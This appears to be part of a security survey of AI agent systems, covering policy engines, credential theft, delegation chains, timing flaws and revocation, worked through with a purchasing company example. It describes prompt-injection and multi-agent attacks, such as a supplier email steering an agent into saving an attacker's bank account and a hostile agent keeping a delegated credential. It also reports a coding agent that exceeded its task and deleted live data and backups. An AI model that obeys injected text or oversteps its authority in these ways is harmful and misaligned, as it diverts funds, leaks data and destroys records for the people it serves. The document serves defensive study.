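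Other components can also undo a correct policy decision. OBPE sometimes adds conditions to an agent's database query so that the agent sees fewer records. In 116 of the main trials, the simulated database processed the combined query incorrectly, and in 65 of these it applied too broad a filter. Leaving out all 116 trials barely changed the overall results, but a real database with this fault could expose records that the policy was supposed to hide.

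### Who can change the policy

An agent that can edit the policy engine's code or rules can allow itself anything. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses hardware to protect the code. Omega runs agents at a lower processor privilege level than the component that enforces the policy, and the processor prevents agents from accessing that component's memory. Omega also keeps a log that reveals tampering. It doesn't defend against physical attacks or denial of service, and the hardware can't detect a badly written rule.

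The purchasing company should also keep the rules out of the shared store, where a fooled agent might change them. OBPE separates the rules into two sets, one written by the data's owner and one by the agent's builder. The owner's rules limit what any agent may do, and the builder can add restrictions but can't remove the owner's.

People can also weaken a policy without noticing. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial services, where staff gradually raise an agent's limits until it has powers that nobody deliberately gave it. AgenticRei makes each limit part of the policy, so raising one leaves a record.

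Fixed rules suit a payment agent but not a general assistant. A general assistant should send money if the user asks it to refund a customer, but not if the user asks for a summary of their inbox. Sapien therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model uses only the user's request and the documentation of the available tools, and it writes the policy before the agent reads any emails or web pages. Tiffany and colleagues want to preserve policy integrity, meaning that the policy reflects what the user intended.

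This isolation is weaker when some tools come from outsiders, because a poisoned tool description from an outside MCP server could reach the model that writes the policy. Sapien's threat model excludes this attack by assuming that tools behave as documented. A company that uses outside servers would have to review their tool descriptions before Sapien reads them.

Some requests also can't be turned into a policy in advance. If the user asks an assistant to do everything on their to-do list, Sapien first allows the agent only to fetch the list, then writes the rest of the policy from what it contains. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's intent, because the user has chosen to let the list define the task. That is reasonable if only the user can edit the list. But if an employee told the intake agent to do whatever a supplier's email asked, the supplier would in effect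 write the policy.

### Correct rules and false facts

Policies like Sapien's have to use data that the agent finds during the task, some of which may come from an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this doesn't compromise the policy, because attackers can only influence the input to the check and "cannot alter the criteria under which actions are judged".

That is true, but an attacker may not need to alter the criteria. Suppose the purchasing company allows a payment only if all three of these conditions hold:

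- The supplier is approved.
- The amount matches an unpaid invoice.
- The account matches the supplier's record.

A deceptive email from a supplier causes the intake agent to save the attacker's account in an approved supplier's record. When the approved supplier next sends a genuine invoice, the payment agent sends the money to the attacker. The payment meets all three conditions without anyone changing the rules.

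Fixed criteria still limit the attacker, who can't get a payment to an account that appears in no record and has to wait for an unpaid invoice. But how well the policy protects the company depends on how secure the supplier records are.

Sapien's security results are a poor measure of the risk that a false record will satisfy a correct rule. The researchers assumed that the attacker controlled the agent and asked whether the policy would allow the attacker's goal. They sorted the attacks that got through into three groups, none of which covers this risk.

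Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee holds only if the facts it receives are faithful. OBPE also assumes that its outside information is trustworthy. Qin and colleagues offer the principle that untrusted data may inform an agent's reasoning but must not authorise its actions. The purchasing system breaks this principle if the policy engine accepts a supplier status or bank account that the intake agent copied from an email.

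For each rule, the company should list the facts the rule depends on and everyone who can change them. These facts most need restricted editing rights or provenance labels.

### Harmful sequences

A rule applied to each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several actions. If the policy engine allows any payment up to €5,000, an attacker who wants €19,600 can request four payments of €4,900.

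A stateful policy takes earlier actions into account. Suppose a user asks an assistant to refund whoever sent them money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and the agent could then pay anyone. Sapien's policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount it found there. Sapien turns the policy into a map of permitted steps, tracks where the agent is on the map and what earlier steps returned, and blocks any call that doesn't fit.

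However, each Sapien policy covers only one task. If the attacker requested the four payments in four separate tasks, each task would have its own policy, which would not cover the other three payments.

FORGE records events in a graph that connects each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it, including events from other agents. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret file may have influenced the email. The agent can still read either file and can email outsiders in other cases. But FORGE's language has no built-in concept of time, so anyone writing a daily spending limit has to handle the dates themselves.

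The OBPE tests produced a real example of a harmful sequence of requests. OBPE hid customers' email addresses from an agent but let it search by address and see how many records matched. The agent searched for part of a company's address and got two matches, then searched for two people's names and got one match each. It worked out who was behind the hidden addresses without seeing any of them. As with supplier B's pump price, permitted facts revealed the secret. The released version of OBPE has no rules based on earlier requests. Limiting the number of searches could help.

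### What verification covers

People can verify a policy engine only if its rules have a precise meaning. FORGE's Datalog rules always produce a single answer in finite time, and software can check them for contradictions before anyone uses them. Sapien's rules can include ordinary Python code, which can express more but is harder to analyse. A language model also writes that code new for each task, usually without anyone reviewing it.

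Even a mathematical proof covers only part of a decision. Palumbo and colleagues note that Cedar, an Amazon policy language that OBPE also uses, has a formally verified method for evaluating rules. That verification covers step 4 of the sequence above, but not whether the enforcement point intercepts every payment or whether the supplier's status is true. Millstone and colleagues prove that, in their model, restrictions on an agent can't widen the owner's limits, but they rely on tests to check that the software matches the model. Neither group claims to have proved the whole path from interception to execution.

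### Rules that miss the user's intent

A policy engine that works correctly will still enforce a mistaken rule. In one test, Sapien wrote a policy that specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money. In another, it misspelled a field name, so the policy left the real field unrestricted.

People make similar mistakes, and can easily write a plausible rule that omits something they took for granted. In an illustrative policy from Joshi and colleagues, a payments agent needs approval from the treasury to make a large payment. The rule checks that the treasury issued the approval, but doesn't check which payment it was for. Unless another component matches the approval to the payment, an approval for one payment could allow a different one.

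When a language model translates a company's written policy into formal rules, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. Neither check would catch a requirement that the company forgot to write down.

Some intentions can't be expressed as a precise rule. Code can check that an email goes to Alice, but not whether it fairly summarises a document. Sapien lets a policy ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question like this. An attacker might fool that model, but the email would still have to go to Alice, because the model's answer can only add a restriction. Most attacks that got past Sapien depended on this kind of judgement about meaning, usually because the harm was in text the agent wrote.

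### What the four designs trust

| Design | Who writes the rules | What it has to trust | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | A person, or a language model whose translation someone checks | Its coverage of the agent's actions, and the facts it receives | Actions outside its coverage, and mistakes in the policy |
| AgenticRei | The organisation | Its description of each action, and the authorities that issue approvals | Attacks on the agent's reasoning, and whether the agent carries out its duties |
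| OBPE | The data's owner, with further limits from the agent's builder | The platform that identifies agents, and the software that interprets requests and responses | Messages between agents, malicious policy authors, and the agent's final answer |
| Sapien | A language model, for each task | That model, the user's request, and the tools' documentation | Harmful or vague requests, and attacks that only stop the agent from working |

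The purchasing company's payments follow the same few rules every day, so it has little reason to trust a language model to write a new policy for each one. FORGE's graph would help it trace a payment back through the intake agent to an email. OBPE would be more useful for controlling what the intake agent can read. Sapien better suits an assistant whose tasks are unpredictable.

### How well they worked

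AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, has 97 everyday tasks in areas such as banking and travel. With GPT-4o as the agent, FORGE reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. In both tests, the agent also used a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each tool result.

On the same benchmark, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of attacks. This result isn't directly comparable with FORGE's because the tests measured different things. The FORGE test counted successful attacks on a real model, where many attempts failed even without a policy. The Sapien test assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, so every attack would have succeeded without a policy.

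Even a simple list of permitted tools blocked 83% to 87% of attacks in the Sapien test, because many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Tiffany and colleagues therefore also tested Sapien on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, with attacks that misuse the tools each task requires. Sapien blocked 64.6% of these attacks, and the list blocked 32.4%. This result is more relevant to the purchasing company, because an attacker who wants money would use the payment tool.

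AIRGuard reduced the attack success rate from 36.3% to 5.5% on another benchmark, AgentTrap, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega's policies prevented a range of attacks on MCP systems. Joshi and colleagues haven't tested AgenticRei against attacks, and their prototype only simulates credential checks.

Checking an action takes little time. FORGE typically took less than a millisecond in a customer service test, and AgenticRei took less than ten milliseconds. Writing a policy is much slower. Sapien took an average of 43 to 100 seconds to write one for each AgentDojo task, depending on the model, often longer than the task itself would have taken.

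### The cost in useful work

The evidence partly supports the main objection to strict policies, which is that they stop agents from doing their jobs. With FORGE, the agent completed 62.5% of AgentDojo tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 83.7%. With OBPE, agents did what the user asked in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%.

Millstone and colleagues reply that some of this work should never have been done. Their 71 tasks included ten that the policy was meant to refuse and two it was meant to hold for approval, and they counted all twelve as unfinished. The share of trials in which the agent did the permitted work without a leak or forbidden change rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. But only five of the tasks needed no intervention from OBPE, so the test can't show how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

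Enforcement can even help an agent complete its tasks. FORGE raised the average success rate on airline customer service tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of the three models did slightly worse with it. Success in those tasks depends partly on following the airline's rules, and an agent that tried to break one got an explanation and could try again.

More precise rules also interfere less with harmless tasks. Palumbo and colleagues compared their policy with a stricter one that blocks important actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. Security was about the same, but the agent completed 33.2% of the harmless tasks under the stricter policy and 62.5% under theirs. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent completed 76% of harmless tasks with AIRGuard, compared with 52% and 42% with two other defences. With Sapien, the agent completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's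 97 tasks, depending on the model.

An agent can recover from some refusals if it knows the reason. Sapien shows the agent the condition that failed. On Toolathlon, agents found an acceptable action within one retry after 84% of refusals, but on AgentDojo, they later made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals. OBPE gives no reason, because an explanation could reveal information about the policy or the data. Sapien's results depend less on keeping the policy secret, since its tests included a simulated attacker who could read it.

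The objection is fairly weak for the payment agent, because it has one job and the company can describe a proper payment quite precisely. The intake agent handles a much wider variety of requests, so strict rules would obstruct it more often. Instead of refusing unusual requests, the company could hold them for an employee to approve. Millstone and colleagues warn that people who receive too many of these requests may start approving them automatically, and recommend reviewing the policy if the number rises.

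## Compromised identities and delegated authority

When the payment agent proposes a payment, the policy engine's decision depends partly on which agent is asking. The agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a secret key or a token. A token is a string of characters that a login service issues to grant certain permissions. An attacker can steal the credential or influence the agent that holds it, and the log may look the same in both cases.

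### Four cases behind one log entry

Four events could have produced a log entry showing that the intake agent authenticated correctly and requested a €4,000 payment.

| Case | What happened | What authentication proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Someone copied the intake agent's key and sent the request from another computer | The sender has a valid key | Whether the sender is the intake agent |
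| Impersonated agent | An attacker registered a different agent under the intake agent's name | The sender has the key registered under that name | Whether the right agent registered it |
| Steered agent | A supplier's email contained an instruction, and the intake agent followed it | The request came from the intake agent | Whose wishes the request reflects |
| Agent that exceeds its task | An employee asked the intake agent to check an invoice, and it also requested the payment | The request came from the intake agent | Whether anyone authorised the request |

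The company needs to know whether the key was stolen or the agent was steered, because the remedies differ. Replacing the key locks out a thief, but a steered agent would receive the new key and could follow instructions in the next email. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warn in their guidance of compromised agents that approve payments while looking legitimate in audit logs.

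Many keys and tokens work for anyone who has them, including attackers who steal them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, points out that these credentials don't prove identity and that people often leave them readable in configuration files and logs.

Drift, an AI chat agent from the company Salesloft, had OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' records in Salesforce, a system for managing sales. Google found that from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). Google put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700 (The Hacker News, *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*,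 2025).

Larsen and colleagues don't explain how the attacker obtained the tokens, but nothing they report suggests that anyone manipulated Drift's language model. The account name alone could not distinguish the attacker's requests from Drift's. They advised customers to check the logs for activity by Drift's account and to search for network addresses and software names that the attacker had used.

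**Impersonation** doesn't require the genuine agent's key. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation on OWASP's list of risks to agents, gives an example similar to the copied A2A card. An attacker registers a fake agent under a real agent's description and can then read or change the messages other agents send it.

**A steered agent** uses its real credentials. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, based on a Copilot vulnerability called EchoLeak, an employee asks the assistant to summarise an email thread. Hidden text in one message leads the assistant to send earlier emails and attachments to an outsider. Every access check passes because the assistant has the employee's permissions.

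**An agent can exceed its task** without an attacker being involved. NIST warns that agents with broad goals may pursue them in unexpected ways, including by using orphaned credentials, which still work but which nobody manages any more. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) gives a brief second-hand account of a recent incident with a coding agent. The incident reportedly began with a credential mismatch in a staging environment (a copy of a system used for testing) and ended when a single call deleted the live data and the backups.

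Rahman and colleagues attribute the incident to broad tool authority and weak confirmation, among other things, and describe no attack. They don't say whether someone gave the agent the credential it used or the agent found it. If the agent found it, the company also failed to protect its credentials. In either case, a genuine agent exceeded its task.

### The confused deputy

The steered agent is the AI version of an old problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

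The user could not have written to that file directly. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two authorities, the user's and its own, and no way to keep them apart. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

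Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control.

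The payment agent is in the same position as the compiler. It receives an invoice number from the intake agent and pays with its own bank credential. With capabilities, an employee who approved an invoice would create a permission to pay that invoice once, and the intake agent would have to include that permission in its payment request. A supplier's email could still lead the intake agent to request a second payment, but the agent would have no second permission to send.

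This protection is weaker if a language model chooses the capability. An intake agent that holds capabilities for ten approved invoices could be tricked into sending the wrong capability. Ordinary code should attach the capability that belongs to the task.

Agents can also pass on whole credentials by accident. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant leaks a powerful GitHub token to a less privileged agent when handing over a task. An attacker then asks the second agent to make private code public, and the token allows it to do so.

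### How a request loses its origin

A deputy is harder to supervise when it works through other deputies. In the finding that A2ABreak's researchers call multi-hop identity loss, the original requester disappears from view at the first handover. With the purchasing company's agents, the attack would go like this:

1. An employee logs in and asks the intake agent to check a pump price.
2. The intake agent delegates the task to the pricing agent, using its own credentials. Nothing in the message identifies the employee.
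3. The pricing agent, which an attacker controls, delegates the task to a market data agent.
4. The market data agent needs access to a trade database where the purchasing company has an account. It pauses the task and returns a status that means "authorisation required".
5. The status travels back through the pricing agent and the intake agent to the employee. It doesn't show who made the original request, how long the chain is or which agent needs the access.
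6. The employee assumes that the intake agent is asking and obtains a credential from the database's owner, who can't see the chain either.
7. The credential travels down the chain. The pricing agent passes it on but keeps a copy to use later.

In this attack, every agent, including the hostile one, follows the A2A specification. The specification requires agents to protect credentials, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce this across a chain of agents, because the protocol never identifies the agent that should receive the credential. A task can also pause any number of times, so the attacker could collect several credentials.

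The employee is a weak safeguard here because people who get too many approval requests may approve them automatically. NIST compares this to an existing attack that floods people with login prompts until they accept one.

The company can act without waiting for a new version of A2A. Each connection has its own authentication, so the intake agent's software can tell that the request came from the pricing agent, and it could show this to the employee. The software could also refuse to send any credential to an outside agent, which would prevent the theft, but the pricing agent could no longer do jobs that need the database.

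Lotfi and colleagues also place widened authorisation scope at the same pause. They say it threatens both confidentiality and integrity, but they don't describe an attack. In one plausible version, the market data agent needs a single search, but the employee receives a request for full access to the account. An employee who can't see which agent is asking can hardly judge how much access it needs.

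### Repairs and what they stop

Any fix requires agents to have their own identities. NIST criticises the common practice of giving an agent a person's password, because the log then can't show whether the person or the agent acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that A2A carry a signed record of the original requester and the delegation chain. They also want credentials that only the intended holder can use, and only at the intended service. The table also includes short-lived identities and authority that shrinks as agents delegate it, both of which NIST discusses.

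| Repair | How it works | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived workload identity | The platform that runs an agent issues it a credential that soon expires | Use of an old key from a log or configuration file | A thief who acts before the key expires |
| Token exchange with a recorded chain | An agent trades its token for a new one that identifies the user and the agents involved so far | Requests that arrive without their origin | A steered agent, whose record is accurate |
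| Audience restriction | The token works at only one service | Use of the token at a different service | Misuse at the intended service |
| Key-bound token | The sender must also prove that it has a particular private key | Use of a copied token | An attacker who controls the agent or has stolen its key |
| Shrinking authority | Each handover can remove permissions but never add them | An agent gaining power through delegation | Misuse of the permissions that remain |

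In the trade database example, the employee would see a signed record that ends with an unfamiliar market data agent. If the employee still agreed, the database's owner would issue a token that worked only at that database and only with the market data agent's private key. The pricing agent could copy the token as it passed through but could not use it.

The attacker could respond by running the market data agent too. The token would then be bound to the attacker's own key, and every signature would be genuine. The record helps only if someone checks it, or if a rule rejects agents that the company doesn't recognise.

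Key-bound tokens might also have stopped the Drift attacker, depending on where Drift would have kept the private keys. An attacker who can copy a token may also be able to copy a key stored next to it.

### Authority that can only shrink

The last repair in the table has a simple mathematical form. Let R₀ be the set of permissions that the user grants for a task. Let Pₙ be everything that agent number n may ever do, and Rₙ what it may do for this task. Then:

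Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ ∩ Pₙ

The intersection (∩) of two sets of permissions contains only those that appear in both, so no agent can end up with a permission that the previous one lacked.

Suppose the employee grants three permissions: read the quote, read past orders and search the trade database.

| Agent | Everything it may ever do (Pₙ) | What it may do for this task (Rₙ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake agent | Read the quote, read past orders, search the database, edit delivery dates | Read the quote, read past orders, search the database |
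| 2. Pricing agent | Read the quote, search the database, update a price list | Read the quote, search the database |
| 3. Market data agent | Search the database, export the database | Search the database |

The market data agent may export the database for other customers, but not for this task, because the employee never granted that permission. If the database checked only what the agent may do in general, it would allow the export. The same rule might have prevented the coding agent's deletion. If its task covered only the staging environment, the intersection would not have included permission to access the live data, whatever its credential allowed.

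The formula would block every invoice payment, because the intake agent has no permission to pay and so could not pass that permission to the payment agent. Giving the intake agent permission to pay would satisfy the formula but make the system less safe. It would be better to let the intake agent carry a permission it can't use itself, such as a token bound to the payment agent's key.

Shrinking authority at each handover doesn't limit the agents' combined authority. An agent with a €4,000 limit could delegate to two others with the same limit, and they could spend €8,000 between them. Preventing this requires a stateful policy that counts both agents' payments together.

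### What the standards cover so far

Several of these repairs are internet standards that predate today's agents. Lotfi and colleagues cite three OAuth specifications from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Two from 2020 cover token exchange and naming the intended service, and one from 2023, called DPoP, covers key-bound tokens. For workload identities, NIST points to an established framework called SPIFFE. NIST also says that companies can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

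Standards for chains of agents are less mature. NIST describes Transaction Tokens as an attempt to carry authorisation details along a chain of people and agents so that authority decreases along the way. Its list of emerging standards includes WIMSE, which deals with the identities of programs that work across several systems. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification covers communication between applications and policy engines. It could let a company replace its policy engine without rewriting every enforcement point, but it doesn't establish who made the original request.

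NIST's project on agents is at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, raises basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue and revoke its keys. NIST invited comments until 2 April. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session notice, reports over 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. NIST is still requesting feedback to help determine the scope on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

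The threat modelling subgroup of the OpenID Foundation's AI identity group wrote *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), which answers a separate NIST request about the security of agents.

One of the concept paper's questions is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. A temporary identity is less useful to a thief because it expires with the task, and it ties each log entry to a particular task. A fixed identity makes it easier to hold an agent's owner responsible and to block an agent that keeps misbehaving. The purchasing company could give each agent a permanent identifier and issue it a new token for each task.

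### Calculating the blast radius

These choices determine how much an attacker gains from compromising an agent. Yang and colleagues note that the impact depends on the authority an attacker can reach through other participants, as well as on which participants they can reach. An analyst can work this out by drawing a graph with these arrows:

- from each agent to the credentials it holds
- from each credential to whatever it opens
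- from each store to any credentials inside it
- from each agent to any other agent that accepts its delegated tasks

The blast radius of a component is everything the analyst can reach by following the arrows from it.

Suppose the payment agent has one broad credential that gives it access to the company's bank account, the policy engine's rules and the entire shared store. The account contains €250,000, and someone has saved the company's key for the pricing service in the store. A narrower token would allow only one €4,000 payment to the account on file and let the agent read that supplier's record.

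| | Broad credential | Task-specific token |
|---|---|---|
| Reached in one step | The credential | The token |
| Reached in two steps | Bank account, policy engine's rules, shared store | One payment, one supplier's record |
| Reached in three steps | Key for the pricing service | Nothing |
| Reached in four steps | Company's account with the pricing service | Nothing |
| Total | 6 items | 3 items |
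| Money within reach | €250,000, payable to anyone | €4,000, payable only to the account on file |

Counting the items makes the broad credential look only twice as bad, so the analyst should also record what each item is worth. The broad credential would also let an attacker bypass the policy engine.

The token limits the damage if an attacker steals only that token. An attacker who controls the payment agent also receives every new token it gets. If the agent pays 30 invoices of €4,000 a day, the attacker has access to €120,000 in daily payments. Each token still fixes the account to be paid, so the attacker profits only if a supplier's record contains a false account.

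The Drift theft shows why the analyst should keep following the arrows beyond the first data store. After exporting the Salesforce data, the attacker searched it for other credentials, including passwords, keys for AWS and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe that collecting credentials was the main aim. A customer who looked only at Drift's permissions would have missed every system beyond Salesforce that those credentials opened.

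On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens for Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

For the purchasing company, the easiest improvement is to delete the pricing key from the shared store, which removes two of the six items. Larsen and colleagues recommend using tools that scan for such forgotten credentials. The graph still omits anything an agent can achieve by persuading another agent, since that requires no credential.

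## Timing gaps between a check and an action

At 10:00:00, the payment agent reads that a supplier is approved. At 10:00:05, an employee suspends the supplier after a fraud warning. At 10:00:08, the agent pays. The agent uses its own credential and stays within its authority, but the approval that justified the payment is no longer in force.

In a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, a program checks something, the thing it checked changes, and the program acts on the old result. This kind of flaw is decades older than AI agents. In a classic case, a program with high privileges checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a different file, and the program writes to that one. Programmers can avoid this by getting a fixed reference to the file at the start and using it for every later step, so changing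 what the name points to has no effect.

### Why agents widen the gap

Conventional software often acts within a tiny fraction of a second of checking, but an agent's model has to read the result and work out what to do next. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent that controls a desktop computer by looking at screenshots. Over ten tasks, the gap between the screenshot and the click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A policy check takes milliseconds, so a faster policy engine would barely shorten the gap.

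A long task can stretch the gap between a check and an action to hours. If a payment agent reads a supplier record in the morning and waits until the afternoon for an approval, its prompt still contains the morning's copy, with nothing to show whether the record has since changed.

Parallel agents make it more likely that something will change between a check and an action. *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a support agent and an operations agent that work on the same ticket database. If every other agent edits a given record about once a minute, at random times, a 6.5-second gap has a 10% chance of containing an edit when there is one other agent, and a 42% chance when there are five.

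*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and traces several apparently separate problems to one cause: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". The examples include files, web pages, permissions and tool descriptions.

### Data that change after the agent reads them

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this flaw in AgentDojo's everyday tasks. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and labelled each by hand. They counted a task as vulnerable if one call read something and a later call assumed that it hadn't changed, and 56 of the 66 were. The labels show where a change could cause harm, but they don't measure how often that would happen.

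The researchers tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the plan.** GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and software stops the agent before it completes such a pair. This caught only 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent produced.
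- **Fusing tools.** A single tool makes both calls, so the model doesn't have to think between them. In a test with the messaging app Slack, this cut the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, which is 83%, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. They may have counted only the vulnerabilities that their monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about 8, and 8 out of 66 is 12%. If so, most of the vulnerabilities were still there but undetected. The fall to 8% is also a difference of only about three tasks. The shorter gap is a more convincing result, but it helps only with pairs of tools that someone has recognised as risky.

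In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents that use web browsers in 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 while the agent is deciding, then changes to $700 before the agent clicks.

All ten agents failed every case in which a value changed or something expired, such as a one-time password. Seven also clicked the wrong thing when the page layout moved. The other three identified a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, so they still clicked the right one when it moved. Similarly, a fixed supplier ID would stop the payment agent from paying the wrong supplier, but not from using an old account number for the right one.

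Warning the agent in its prompt that pages might change made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then added software that recorded changes to the page while the model was thinking, and cancelled the action if it found any. They tested this on one agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times, and none of the attacks worked. The software added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click.

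The disadvantage is that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also cancel an action, and busy pages change constantly. The test counted successful attacks but not completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much useful work the agent would lose.

### Checking and acting in one step

The most reliable fix is to combine the check and the action into a single step that nothing can interrupt, which databases can do. For example, one command could confirm that the supplier is approved and the invoice is unpaid, then mark the invoice as "being paid". If an employee suspended the supplier at the same moment, the database would finish one change before starting the other.

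Fused tools come close to this, but the two calls still run one after the other. The model also can't consider the first call's result before the second runs, so the condition has to be precise enough for ordinary code to check, such as "pay if the invoice is unpaid" rather than "reply if the email seems urgent".

A single step also works only within one system. Neither the company's database nor the bank can stop the other from acting, so the company should mark the invoice first, then contact the bank, and remove the mark if the bank confirms that the payment failed.

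**Version numbers** help when the model has to run between the check and the action. The store gives each record a number that goes up whenever the record changes. Suppose the agent reads version 7 of a supplier record and later sends a request to mark the invoice for payment only if the record is still at version 7. If an employee has suspended the supplier in the meantime, the record is at version 8 and the store rejects the request. The agent then has to read the record again and reconsider the payment.

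Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers should similarly carry out a click only if the relevant part of the page still matches what the agent saw. Browsers don't currently offer this.

Version numbers cause extra work if a record changes often, because even a new delivery date would needlessly block a payment. The company should therefore give the account and supplier status their own version number. This still wouldn't protect against an account number that was already false when the agent first read it.

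### Approvals that no longer match the action

Suppose the payment agent asks an employee at 9:00 to approve invoice 117, for €4,000. The employee checks the supplier's account and approves the payment at 11:00. At 11:05, a supplier's email leads the intake agent to change the account in the store. The payment agent pays at 11:10, and the money goes to the new account.

The approval was genuine, but it covered only an invoice number. Sending the payment agent only the number keeps injected text out of the task, but leaves code to look up the account later, possibly after the employee has checked it.

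The company can tie each approval to the exact supplier, account, amount and invoice. The enforcement point saves these values when it shows them to the employee, then compares them with the payment just before releasing it. If any differ, the approval is void. The employee must see the saved values rather than an agent's summary, which could be wrong. The approval should also work only once and expire after a reasonable time.

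This creates more approval requests, because even a legitimate correction voids the earlier approval. The company should therefore leave details that don't affect whether the payment is right, such as the delivery date, out of the approval.

Rashidi describes a security analysis of add-on skills for coding agents, which criticised a system for letting one approval last indefinitely. If an add-on's publisher later released a harmful update, the update could run under the approval for the old version.

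Software can also act before the user has given permission. In versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111, code from an untrusted project could run before the user agreed to a prompt asking whether to trust it. Anthropic has since fixed this.

### Permissions that outlive their revocation

An enforcement point may save time by reusing a recent decision or accepting any token that hasn't expired. If the company revokes a permission in the meantime, the enforcement point may keep allowing the actions that permission covered.

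When an attacker takes over an agent, the exposure window has three parts:

Exposure window = time to detect + time to revoke + time until the last enforcement point obeys

An attacker can keep using whichever enforcement point is last to apply a revocation, until it does so. If the payment gateway applies the revocation within a minute but the shared store takes 15, the attacker can continue to read the store for 15 minutes.

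Suppose an attacker takes over the intake agent, which makes 20 calls a minute to the store. The company notices after 10 minutes and revokes the agent's access a minute later. The store accepts tokens for 15 minutes after they are issued without checking whether they are still valid, and the agent got a new one just before the revocation. The attacker therefore has access for 10 + 1 + 15 = 26 minutes, enough for up to 520 calls. The table shows how improving different parts of this process would change the result.

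| Change | Detect (min) | Revoke (min) | Obey (min) | Window (min) | Maximum calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 15 | 26 | 520 |
| Tokens last 1 minute | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 240 |
| Company notices after 1 minute | 1 | 1 | 15 | 17 | 340 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 60 |

Shortening the token lifetime from 15 minutes to one reduces the attacker's calls by only a little more than half, because the attacker makes 200 of the remaining 240 before anyone notices. The next step is therefore to improve detection.

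If the company instead revokes access for an ordinary reason, such as the end of a contract, there is nothing to detect. The window would then be 16 minutes with the longer tokens and two minutes with the shorter ones.

Short-lived tokens also make agents more dependent on the service that issues them. An agent whose tokens last one minute has to get a new one every minute, so if that service fails, all the agents soon stop working.

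**Pushed revocation** means notifying every enforcement point as soon as access is revoked, instead of waiting for tokens to expire. A notification can get lost, so each enforcement point should also require a regular signal and refuse requests if it stops arriving. A network fault could then block legitimate work.

Verik's *The Revocation Horizon* describes an experimental credential system that cut the time revoked credentials keep working by a factor of 90 compared with OAuth 2.0. The researchers tested revocation across a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents. In tests with real agents, the system made tool calls take 0.71% longer, and no agent made a tool call after losing its credential.

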